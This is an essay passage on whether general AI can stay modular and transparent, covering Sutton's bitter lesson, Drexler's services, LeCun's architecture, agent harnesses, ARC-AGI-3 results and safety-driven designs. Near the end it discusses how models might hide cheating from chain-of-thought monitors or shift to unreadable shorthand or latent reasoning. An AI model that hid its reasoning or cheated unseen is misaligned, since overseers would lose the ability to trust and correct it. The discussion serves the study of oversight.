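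Now suppose the interface carries only the most likely word. The route module receives "fifteen" from a speech module that gets these two words right 95% of the time. The odds are now 0.95 × 0.1 to 0.05 × 0.9, or about two to one for gate 15, so the route module sends her to what is probably the wrong gate. Neither module has malfunctioned, and the route module's choice was the best one given the message it received.

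This is an instance of the data-processing inequality in information theory. If X is the sound, Z the message that a module computes from it, and Y the fact that a later module needs, then the information that Z carries about Y cannot exceed the information in X:

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

Nothing is lost if the message keeps everything relevant to Y. An engineer could pass on the word probabilities, for example, and the airport assistant would get this case right. But if the company later wants the assistant to offer anxious travellers a human guide, it will need to know how she sounded, which the probabilities don't include. The makers of a narrow product can list what its later parts will need, but nobody can do that for a system meant to do almost anything. This is probably the best reason to think that fixed interfaces conflict with general intelligence in particular. End-to-end training avoids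 the problem because the final error determines what each part passes on.

The conflict is not quite conclusive, because people in large organisations communicate mainly through language, which also discards most of what the speaker knows. They can still work together partly because listeners can ask questions. A route module that could request a confidence estimate for its input would also have found gate 50, so the loss is worst when messages go only one way and designers fix their content in advance.

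Errors also compound along a chain of stages. If ten stages each succeed 95% of the time, independently, and the whole system fails whenever one of them fails, it succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). When engineers train all the stages together, a later stage can learn to correct an earlier stage's typical mistakes. If later stages correct half of these errors, the system succeeds about 78% of the time, and if they correct nine in ten, about 95%. The driving planner that left extra room for fast-moving "pedestrians" made this kind of correction. Such adaptation reduces compounding errors, but it also makes the parts harder to replace.

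Engineers can limit compounding errors without joint training if they can check each stage's output. If a check catches every failure and the stage then tries once more with the same 95% chance of success, each stage succeeds 99.75% of the time and all ten succeed about 97.5% of the time. Such checks are easy to write for arithmetic but hard for a summary that may have left out the main point.

Training on final results alone might seem hopeless for a long chain, since the learner never sees which step went wrong. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) contains a theorem that makes this less worrying. It concerns a learner that has to predict the outcome of applying one unknown rule M times in a row. The difficulty of learning a single step is measured by its Littlestone dimension L, the number of mistakes that an ideal learner may have to make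 in the worst case. For the whole chain, this number grows no faster than

L × log(M × L)

If L is 10, going from 10 steps to 1,000 only doubles the bound. But the theorem bounds the mistakes of an ideal learner, not the computation a real learner needs to find the rule.

### One network for many tasks

A general system also has to do unrelated things well, and researchers used to doubt that one network could learn them together. In *One Network Fits All?*, Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021) quoted a 1991 warning that training a single network on different subtasks generally causes strong interference, slow learning and poor generalization. They proved that this need not happen if each input includes a code identifying its task and the codes form well-separated clusters. A two-layer network can then learn from a mixture of all the tasks, using as much data as the separate tasks would need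 in total, times a factor that grows only polynomially with the number of tasks. Nobody has to sort the data by task beforehand or build a module for each one.

Some ways of coding the tasks require far more data. If a series of h yes-or-no choices among d attributes determines the task, the data requirement grows roughly as d^h. When h and d are both ten, d^h is ten billion, though there are only 1,024 tasks. Agarwala and colleagues also noted that, according to older results in cryptography, no method can efficiently learn to run arbitrary programs from examples. Their work was a useful answer to the interference objection in 2021, but it covered very wide, shallow networks, and practice soon went far beyond it.

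Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 and o1 (December 2024) at 142.3. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. The best score therefore rose about as much in the thirteen months to September 2026 as in the 21 months after GPT-4. A point on the index has no everyday meaning, and the index can only reflect abilities that have benchmarks.

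The research organisation METR uses a more intuitive unit, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later corrected a modelling assumption that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to test such models. The tasks also mostly involve software, and a model that succeeds half of the time is far from dependable.

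Even with these limits, the growth is strong evidence that systems can become much more general without being transparent, and without modules whose jobs people have chosen. It is weaker evidence that they have to give these qualities up, since no one has spent comparable sums on an alternative. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes an alternative for perception, in which specialist modules for sight, sound and language exchange predictions, as brain regions seem to. Luthra grants that large end-to-end models perform remarkably well. Her own evidence is a small test in which a language model's internal representations became more stable when she divided them by subject.

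### Replies from Brooks and Glasmachers

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that these systems still depended on human ingenuity, but in different places. Successful image classifiers used convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position, so the network does not have to learn separately that a cat on the left is also a cat on the right. People had designed that, chosen the training method, collected the pictures and written the labels. Krizhevsky's team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, because a person knows that a mirrored leopard is still a leopard.

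Brooks was wrong to think that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this property of images for itself. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with almost no built-in knowledge of images. When trained on about 1.3 million pictures, these scored a few percentage points lower than comparable convolutional networks. When trained on between 14 million and 300 million pictures, they matched or beat the best convolutional networks and needed less computation. The drive-time example has the same crossover. But Brooks was largely right that people were moving their knowledge into the data, because the extra pictures all came with labels.

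He also wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including energy and human effort. He noted that a human brain runs on 20 watts and that a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs many. Because computer chips were improving more slowly, he doubted that the cheap computation Sutton's argument relied on would last. Companies have so far made up for the slowdown by buying far more chips, so the lesson has continued to hold, but not for the reason Sutton gave.

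Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, had already objected that designers divide a hard problem into modules and then ignore the division by training everything at once from random weights. He tested this with tiny modules that only had to reproduce their input, one of ten symbols, after passing it through only four units. A single module learned easily, but each module added to the chain multiplied the training needed by about ten. With five modules, eight out of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations. The training needed grew in much the same way when all the modules shared the same weights, so that the chain applied one rule repeatedly, as in the theorem about long chains. The network had seen every possible input, so the difficulty was in finding the solution, not a lack of data.

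In another experiment, a robot had to plan five moves at once on a small board. One module learned how the board responds to each move, and another chose the moves. Each could easily learn its part if the other was already in place. When both learned at the same time, the robot succeeded in only 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, it ended up turning on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. It never explored enough to learn how the board worked, and without that knowledge it had no reason to explore. Glasmachers could solve this by training the first module on random moves before training the second.

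He acknowledged that his examples were somewhat contrived and that he had no general replacement for end-to-end training. Engineers have since found ways around much of the problem. Shortcut connections, which his chains lacked, carry signals past each block of a network, and they helped the taxi network's 48 blocks learn together. His advice about training order has held up better. He thought it inefficient to train a vision module from rare rewards when it could learn to see beforehand, and laboratories now train language models to predict text before using rewards to improve them. His experiments also limit the argument about compounding errors, because joint training corrects mistakes only once the parts are good enough to give each other useful signals.

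### Sutton on language models

Sutton doubts that large language models are a good example of the bitter lesson, though people often cite it in their support. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge through text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example, because text allowed enormous scaling at first but the supply on the internet is finite. He described the fluent use of language as an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint is that the weights stop changing once people start using the model.

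Patel objected that a language model could be a foundation for later learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because researchers become attached to the knowledge they started with. He was generalising from the same few cases, and he admitted that his psychological explanation was speculation.

Sutton has also been more positive about some current systems. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks a model that only imitates cannot tell which of its new ideas are good. He credits AlphaProof, which has its mathematical steps formally checked, and Claude Code, which can run the programs it writes, with true discovery because they combine generation with evaluation. By that standard, some of the capability growth of 2025 and 2026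 may come from adding the kind of method he favours to models he distrusts.

Sutton's own proposal is an architecture called OaK, for "options and knowledge". The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes an agent that finds features in its experience and sets itself the problem of bringing each one about, as a baby might try to make a toy repeat a sound. Solving the problem gives the agent an option, a way of behaving that it can reuse, and it then learns to predict what happens when it follows that option. These predictions make up its model of the world, which it uses to plan. Sutton thinks the core of such an agent could be something like "five pages of code".

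Sutton cannot build it yet, because neural networks still lose old knowledge, or the ability to learn, when they keep training on new experience. At a talk in Shanghai in July 2026, he said AGI was perhaps 5, 10 or even 20 years away (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). That month he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the idea. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas.

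### Hand-coded knowledge and the four qualities

OaK suggests that Sutton doesn't think the four qualities have to go. People would choose its parts and how they connect, and its code would be short enough to read in an afternoon. Sutton objects to people filling in the contents, such as which features matter or how space works. In the Sequoia interview he stressed that his lesson allows fancy algorithms, provided they scale with computation. A learning method can therefore rest on a good theory and have clear parts even if nobody understands everything it learns. In 2013 Yudkowsky was willing to accept this combination for a vision component.

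Sutton's own cases also include winners that people could inspect. Anyone can follow a line of play through Deep Blue's search tree, as Amodei pointed out. Deep Blue also did not win by computation alone, since its chips recognised roughly 8,000 chess patterns that its makers had chosen. Hidden Markov models have explicit states and a clear mathematical theory, and engineers could improve a recogniser's model of sounds separately from its model of word order. Search, one of the two methods that Sutton singles out for using computation well, is also the method behind A*, with its proof and its readable record. The approaches that lost in chess and in the speech competition relied on knowledge that people had written in by hand.

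The cases from the 2010s are harder to interpret. The SIFT pipeline lost to a network that learned its own features, had no interfaces with fixed meanings, and used a great deal of computation. The interfaces may have been the problem, but the result is equally compatible with the view that they would have done no harm if the features had been learned. The argument from lost information is some reason to blame the interfaces, at least where designers cannot foresee every use.

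Sutton's claim that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" is a different argument against transparency. If he is right, no person will ever read through everything a general intelligence knows. But people may still be able to check individual parts of it, as a driver can look up one junction on a map too large to read in full. Whether learned concepts can be looked up is a separate question from how many there are, and on a small scale the taxi network's intersections could be. To find out whether the qualities themselves hold a system back, a laboratory would have to train two systems with the same data and computation, one with readable parts whose contents it learns and one without that constraint. No one appears to have done this at the scale of the models in Epoch's index.

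## The case for opaque parts in a readable arrangement

In 2013 Yudkowsky was willing to accept a vision component that nobody could read, provided that people understood the architecture around it. Some researchers have since gone further and predicted that AGI will consist of opaque learned parts joined by ordinary software that people can inspect. If they are right, developers can use deep learning wherever it works best and still keep modularity and a good deal of transparency.

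### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposed that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. One of these jobs is developing new services, so the collection can keep extending its range. Drexler thought that a well-integrated system of such services would be a general AI, even if no single agent in it had general abilities.

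He expected broad systems to have a divided structure because knowledge does. Organic chemistry and financial management depend little on each other, so people can learn them in parallel, and so can networks. He argued that merging them in one network would bring little benefit because the work would still divide inside it, where nobody could see. He cited a translation network that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that chose a few of them for each fragment of a sentence. The experts specialised during training without being told to, but in peculiar points of grammar and meaning, so the example is better evidence that networks divide labour than that people can understand the division.

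Such a system has to match each task to a suitable service. Drexler suggested using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network learns to assign so that similar things get similar lists. The system can then compare a task's list q with a service's list k by their cosine similarity:

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

This score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. If each list had only two numbers, one for how much a job involves images and one for how much it involves medicine, reading a chest X-ray might be (0.8, 0.6). A photo captioner at (1, 0) would score 0.8, a drug-interaction checker at (0, 1) would score 0.6, and a classifier of skin lesions at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96. The system would choose the skin classifier, even though it was never trained on lung images. Real embeddings can have thousands of numbers, so they can capture that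 difference. For tasks with no close match, Drexler proposed services that would train a new specialist, though they would be slower and use more resources.

He assumed that the services would stay opaque inside and looked for transparency at their boundaries. Engineers choose what information each component receives, and a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. Engineers can also monitor which services each request uses. Calls to cooking and delivery services are normal for a system that organises food production, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins can trigger a warning, even though nobody can read the network that made the call.

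Drexler did not expect this openness to slow progress. He argued that basic research needs little human intervention because its results do not act directly on the world, and that in applications people have to explain what they want anyway. He also thought researchers should keep studying networks trained end to end with little hand-built structure, since nobody knew their limits, while engineers combined the results with conventional software. On this account, Sutton's lesson applies to making the parts and Simon's parable to assembling them.

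Part of Drexler's forecast soon failed. He expected abilities far from a component's task to be "reliably absent", and gave theorem proving in a vision system as an example. Large language models learned to translate, write programs and do mathematics from the single task of predicting text. Engineers can't infer much about what such a component can do from the task they gave it, so the boundaries between components reveal less than Drexler hoped.

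This does not undermine the arrangement, because its parts do not have to be narrow. In a later essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler describes a system in which some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Monitors check the results and guide revisions. He stresses that these are roles, and that one large model could fill all of them. The next component has to be able to use the plans, so they exist outside any network, and critics can reject a plan that is poorly explained. He thinks the scheme suits projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, while a single agent may do better at driving a car.

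However, filling every role with the same model can let more mistakes through. Suppose a proposer makes a serious mistake in one plan out of ten, and a critic misses one such mistake in ten. If the two fail independently, one plan in 100 gets through with a serious mistake. If the critic is a copy of the proposer and overlooks exactly the mistakes it would make itself, one plan in ten gets through with a serious mistake.

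### A manager and its specialists

By 2023 some people were making the simpler, more commercial argument that a manager program delegating work to specialist programs would outperform any single generalist. ChatGPT often proposed illegal chess moves at that time, but any programmer could pass the position to the chess engine Stockfish and get superhuman play. A chess engine has the rules built in, so it can't break them, and it uses all its computation to find winning moves. Even if a generalist eventually learned to play equally well, the engine would be cheaper to run. The generalist might sensibly use it, just as people buy calculators even though most could become much faster at mental arithmetic.

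The same argument applied to making a video essay. One model could write the script, another could read it aloud and a third could draw the pictures, at a time when a network trained on whole videos would have produced nonsense. That example is now dated, since companies sell single models that generate pictures and speech together. The argument about calculators has held up, since most agents today have a generalist language model as the manager, and it calls on search engines, code interpreters and other conventional programs. Its sub-agents are often copies of the same generalist. So the forecast was right that systems would be assembled from parts, but too confident that the learned parts would be narrow.

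Inside the networks, hybrids of transformers and state-space models have beaten pure versions of either. A related forecast is that AGI might need only about five kinds of neural layer, a few dozen classical algorithms such as graph search to direct them, and one or two dozen tools, such as a physics simulator and a theorem prover. This mixture would not be optimal, but if its efficiency were within a factor of ten of the best possible, developers would probably keep using these parts because they had already invested in them. These numbers are guesses. But if the set of parts does turn out to be small and stable, what people learn about each part will stay useful, whereas a completely new architecture would make much of that knowledge obsolete.

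### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has proposed a more definite list of parts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sets out six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what each possible action would lead to.
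- The cost module rates how bad a predicted state would be for the agent. One part of it is fixed, and training cannot change it, while a trainable part, the critic, predicts future costs.
- The actor searches for a good sequence of actions.
- Short-term memory keeps track of current and predicted states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

To plan, the agent starts from the current state s₀ and considers a sequence of actions a₀, a₁ and so on. The world model W predicts each next state from the last, and the actor looks for the sequence with the smallest total cost C:

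s₍t+1₎ = W(s₍t₎, a₍t₎)

minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s₍T₎)

The agent then performs only the first action, observes the world again and repeats the calculation. This resembles the A* planner with a learned model in place of the map, but A*'s guarantee is lost because the model may be wrong.

The design separates the agent's knowledge from its goals. An engineer could make a self-driving car give more weight to saving energy by changing the fixed cost, and the car would not have to relearn that snow is slippery. But the modules are not fully independent. The engineer would also have to retrain the critic, because it has learned to predict the old cost.

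The diagram is also more readable than the system would be. All six modules are differentiable, so an error signal can flow backwards through them. Developers can use the signal to train the modules together, and the actor can use it to improve its plans. The modules therefore exchange lists of numbers instead of words, and joint training would allow each to adapt to the quirks of the others. LeCun favors this design, and in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) he discusses why he considers language models insufficient. He told Manyika that a pure language model does not search for a solution at all, and that models that generate many answers and pick the best search in a primitive way. In his view the search should take place in an abstract space of learned representations that leaves out unpredictable details, not in language.

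Nobody has shown that the whole design works. Meta AI left open how to build and train the configurator, the module that would have to coordinate the others on an unfamiliar task. In 2026 LeCun still thought a few conceptual breakthroughs were missing.

### One run of an agent

Agents in commercial use in 2026 look more like Drexler's open agency. Suppose an online shop is refunding too much tax, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. The request goes to the harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness combines the request with its standing instructions, a description of each tool and notes from earlier sessions into one text. The model reads this text and writes out some reasoning, followed by either an answer or a request for a tool. A tool request, such as one to search the shop's code for the word "refund", gives the tool's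 name and inputs in a fixed format.

The harness checks that the request is well formed and permitted, runs the search and adds the result to the text. Then it calls the model again, and this loop may repeat hundreds of times. The model's weights do not change during the run, so the harness has to supply whatever the model has learned about the shop.

Partway through, the model asks for a sub-agent to check how the payment provider rounds tax. The harness opens a fresh conversation with a written assignment, runs a model in its own loop there, and returns a short report to the main agent. If the main conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Eventually the model edits the code and the harness runs the shop's tests. If they pass, the model saves some notes for next time and explains the fix to the engineer.

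| Joint | What crosses it | Can engineers swap the part behind it? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and tool | A request in a fixed format, then a result | Yes, usually without changing the model | Yes |
| Session and memory | Saved notes | Yes | Yes, as long as the notes are in plain words |
| Agent and sub-agent | An assignment, then a report | Yes, even for another company's model | Yes, but the report leaves out most of the work |
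| Harness and model | The assembled text | Yes, but instructions written for one model may suit another badly | Yes |
| One model call and the next | The model's reasoning so far | Rarely, since the format may belong to one company | Often only in part |

Drexler's neurotoxin alarm is easy to install in such a system, because every action passes through the harness, which can block it. Finding out why the model generated one search query rather than another is much harder. The engineer has only the model's written reasoning as evidence, and companies often show users only a summary of it or none of it.

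### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

An experiment in September 2026 showed how much the last joint in the table can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the visible notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between calls and compact long conversations.

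Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. These scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before acting. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

Neither harness contains any knowledge of the games, so the Provider Adapter cannot have supplied Astra with the solutions. It mainly let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play worse. Astra's weights therefore held an ability that the Standard harness did not fully bring out.

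The model also mattered a great deal. In the same Standard harness, the newer model scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, which scored 7.8%. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which combines the effects of the model and the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison and admitted that TNW had made it too.

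No single share of the 99.9% can be credited to the harness, because the effects of the harness and the effort setting depend on each other. Changing the harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Raising the effort from "none" to the maximum added 27 points in the Standard harness and only two in the Provider Adapter. TNW also reported that Nvidia had built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. This doesn't show that the two models are equally able, because Nvidia's harness may have given more help than the Provider Adapter does.

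Comparisons with people need the same caution. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, but that result came from the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

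The Standard harness, which keeps readable notes, scored lower and cost more than the Provider Adapter. That is an uncomfortable result for anyone who hopes to connect opaque parts in a readable way. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of readability, because the Standard harness also discards any reasoning that the model does not write into its notes. A harness that kept the full reasoning in plain words might have done as well as the Provider Adapter, but ARC Prize reported no such run.

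A third harness, PRO-LONG, gave a more encouraging result. It let Astra write and run code, which the model used to build its own software for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added one for combat, one for the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. An opaque model had produced a modular program that people could read and test. Because the model chose the modules itself, Sutton's complaint about built-in human knowledge does not apply to this kind of modularity.

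### When every part makes sense

Understanding each part of such a system is not enough to understand the whole. Suppose a company uses one agent to forecast demand for a product from the latest month's orders, and another to order the next month's stock, adding 10% to the forecast in case of a rush. If the first agent mistakes the company's own stock orders for customers' orders, each month's figure will be 1.1 times the last. After twelve months the company will be ordering 1.1¹², or about 3.1, times as much as it did at the start, although its customers are buying no more than before. Every message between the agents is in plain English and looks reasonable.

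Some properties carry over from the parts to the whole. Drexler's point about missing information is an example, since components that never receive a customer's address cannot leak it in any combination. Stability does not carry over in this way, because it depends on the loops that the connections create. A readable arrangement lets engineers find an unstable loop, but they still need a theory of how the parts behave together to rule out such loops beforehand. In the terms used here, the arrangement can be modular and transparent without being compositional or well-founded.

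Drexler accepted that some configurations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He expected developers to learn which architectures do this and avoid them, perhaps with help from AI, and he thought this would be easier than controlling a single agent that modifies itself. He may well be right about which problem is easier, but that does not supply the missing theory.

A readable record can also be too long for a person to check. If an agent starts 100 sub-agents and each takes 100 steps, someone who spends a minute on each step will need about 167 hours to read the record. Companies can use other models to read it, but then people have to trust models that are themselves opaque.

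### Whether the joints will stay readable

A model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, is the most informative connection between parts but may also be the least secure. It is useful to an observer because the model needs it. A transformer performs a fixed number of processing steps for each word it produces. If a problem takes more sequential steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the working, as it is for a person doing long division on paper.

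But developers usually reward a model for reaching the right answer, whether or not it reasons in ordinary English. A private shorthand that reaches the same answer in fewer words takes less compute. In the ARC games, for example, Astra wrote a plan for three successive changes to two coloured mechanisms as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize could decode this note, and people also write algebra in symbols because it is clearer, so such notes are not evidence of concealment. However, a shorthand that no person could decode would earn the same reward.

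The more developers train a model's written reasoning to look good, the less reliable it is as evidence of what the model is doing. If they penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating on a test, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. Better models may also write down less of their reasoning, because they can solve internally what earlier models had to write out.

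Developers could also remove the words. In an ordinary language model, each step ends with the choice of one word, which becomes input to the next step. In latent reasoning, the model instead passes its internal vector, a long list of numbers, straight to the next step. A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, since log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6. A vector of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 64,000 bits. A model would use only a fraction of that capacity, but the difference is still very large. The airport assistant sent its passenger to the wrong gate because one part passed only the likeliest word to the next, and a vector could have carried the uncertainty as well. Training is also easier because an error signal can pass directly through a vector but not through a choice between words. Researchers have built small experimental models that reason this way,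 and LeCun's argument for searching outside language also supports this approach.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen, meaning that it had become harder to tell what a model was doing from its written reasoning. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a problem with its own product. The statement does not show which of these mechanisms was responsible. The hidden reasoning in the Provider Adapter is a separate matter, since ARC Prize could not see it but OpenAI may still be able to read it.

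Readable text is most likely to remain where parts from different makers connect. A conventional program can only act on requests in its declared format, and two models trained separately by different companies have little in common except human language. The two ARC harnesses fit this pattern. The one that every company's model could use kept visible notes, while the one that OpenAI designed for its own models kept the reasoning hidden. A company that supplies the model on both sides of a connection doesn't need readable text there, and OpenAI's hidden version was both cheaper and better at the games.

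## Proposals to build transparent systems for the sake of safety

Some safety researchers want AI systems to be transparent even where companies have no commercial reason to make them so, and several would accept slower progress to achieve this.

### Keeping AI within the human range

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes building systems that solve problems the way people do, so that a chess program would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing why, which covers most of modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. Conjecture accepts that useful systems will need some Magic, but wants engineers to use as little as possible and record where it is. It compares this to the programming language Rust, which rules out certain memory errors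 except in code marked "unsafe", so programmers know where to start looking for them.

The company published few technical details, but an insurance claim shows roughly how such a system might work. Suppose a customer writes that a pipe burst and ruined her floor. A language model extracts the date from the letter, and ordinary code checks that the policy was in force on that day. A second call to the model decides whether the letter describes a sudden burst, which the policy covers, or a slow leak, which it doesn't. Ordinary code then calculates the payment. If the insurer wrongly refuses the claim, a clerk can go through the steps as she would check a colleague's work. The judgement about the leak is still Magic, but it is limited to one question, and the clerk knows which step it belongs to.

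Conjecture mainly aims to keep a system's abilities within the human range, because laws and institutions are designed around that range. As a test, it suggests that an organisation should be able to replace a person with such a system without drastically changing how the organisation behaves. Developers of large networks can't promise anything like this. For example, people were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release.

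Conjecture called its approach "a slower path to get to AGI", but a much safer one. It conceded that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, was stronger and in some sense simpler than Deep Blue, which needed a lot of specialised human work. The company later described the plan as a way to stay below AGI rather than to build it.

One reader of *Cognitive Emulation* objected that other laboratories can't add this work to their own models, so it would matter only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful. As far as outsiders can tell, Conjecture has not yet had that success. By late 2024 the company had released a platform for combining model calls with ordinary code and an early version of a programming language for doing so, but cognitive emulation itself was still the last of five planned phases.

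### One round of constructability

The approach may need much less human labour if language models can write the readable parts. *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes that models write an AI system mostly as plain code and improve it through pull requests, which are changes that someone reviews before they are added to the program.

Suppose a landlord wants a program to pick out urgent repair requests, and has 200 old messages that staff have already sorted. The first version marks a message as urgent if it contains "gas", "flood" or "sparks", and it gets 172 of the 200 right. It wrongly marks ten harmless messages as urgent, such as "the gas engineer left his gloves here". A language model examines these ten and proposes that "gas" should count only if "smell" or "leak" also appears. The program now gets 180 right. The change fixes nine of the ten false alarms, but the program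 now misses a message it used to catch: "the gas alarm keeps going off".

A training procedure that only counted errors would keep this change. A reviewer who reads the new line can see that it ignores gas alarms. Missing one is much worse than making nine unnecessary phone calls, so she asks the model to add "alarm" to the condition, and the program gets 181 right. She accepts this version and keeps the alarm message as a permanent test. If the rule causes trouble later, the landlord can look up when and why it changed and reverse only that change.

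Segerie and Gédéon's best precedent is the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers used an automatic system to test proposed changes. Between versions 1 and 10, its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) rose from 2748 to 3528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. A player with an advantage of D Elo points should win, on average, this share of the available points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

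For Stockfish's 780-point gain, the share is about 99%. So people can greatly improve a readable program without making it much longer, at least in a game with fixed rules.

They also tried recognising a flower in photographs, a task that has always been hard for plain code. They divided the flower into a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head into petals and a disk. Four networks of 960 weights each learned to recognise the petals, disk, leaf and stem, and two tiny ones combined the results. The whole system was right about 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A single ordinary network of about 1,000 weights was right 92% of the time. The divided system used nearly four times as many weights and made three times as many mistakes. People also had to sort the pieces of each picture by hand, because the language models tested for this were too unreliable.

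Replacing the petal network with another, trained separately on slightly different data, did not noticeably reduce accuracy. End-to-end training makes this kind of replacement difficult.

Segerie and Gédéon hoped that such systems would eventually beat opaque ones on some measures, such as running speed and the amount of data needed, but they didn't expect them to be more powerful overall. They saw no conflict with Sutton's bitter lesson, which in their view requires large-scale search and computation but not deep learning. This is a fair reading, because Sutton mainly objects to people writing in the knowledge, and here models would write it. They could not say whether plain code, with or without small networks, could ever match AlphaZero or even GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and they called this question the crux.

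Coding ability is no longer the obvious obstacle to building transparent systems. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take human engineers between two and 17 weeks. But the existing toolkit already defined what the new one should do. The same is true when agents port a finished program to another language, as when Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, was ported to Rust. No finished program in plain code recognises flowers as well as people do, so agents would have to discover one.

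Developers of transparent systems might be able to copy what a trained network has learned. Researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, which suggests that some of what a network learns can exist separately from its weights. However, as Segerie and Gédéon acknowledged, someone would still have to turn those concepts into code. The rewrites of 2026 show that models can produce large amounts of working software, but they are weak evidence that general intelligence can be written as code.

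### A hundred million readable lines

Segerie and Gédéon roughly estimated that such a program might be 100 million lines long, about the size they give for Apple's macOS. They reasoned that someone who learned one concept every minute, day and night, would learn about ten million in 20 years, and they allowed ten lines of code per concept.

A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year would need about 222 years to read a program of 100 million lines. A thousand reviewers could finish in about 12 weeks, but each would know only a thousandth of the program. According to one former employee, Oracle's main database program consists of millions of lines that nobody understands as a whole. Engineers who change one line have to run millions of tests over several days, then adjust obscure settings until the failures stop. Although they can read any line, they treat the program much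 like a black box.

Models can also write code that is readable but badly organised. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes a small program for each skill it learns and reuses it later. Some of its programs are sensible building blocks, such as one for making a chest. Others are too specific, such as one for catching exactly five fish safely, or the second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. Each program is easy to understand on its own, but a library of thousands would be hard to maintain.

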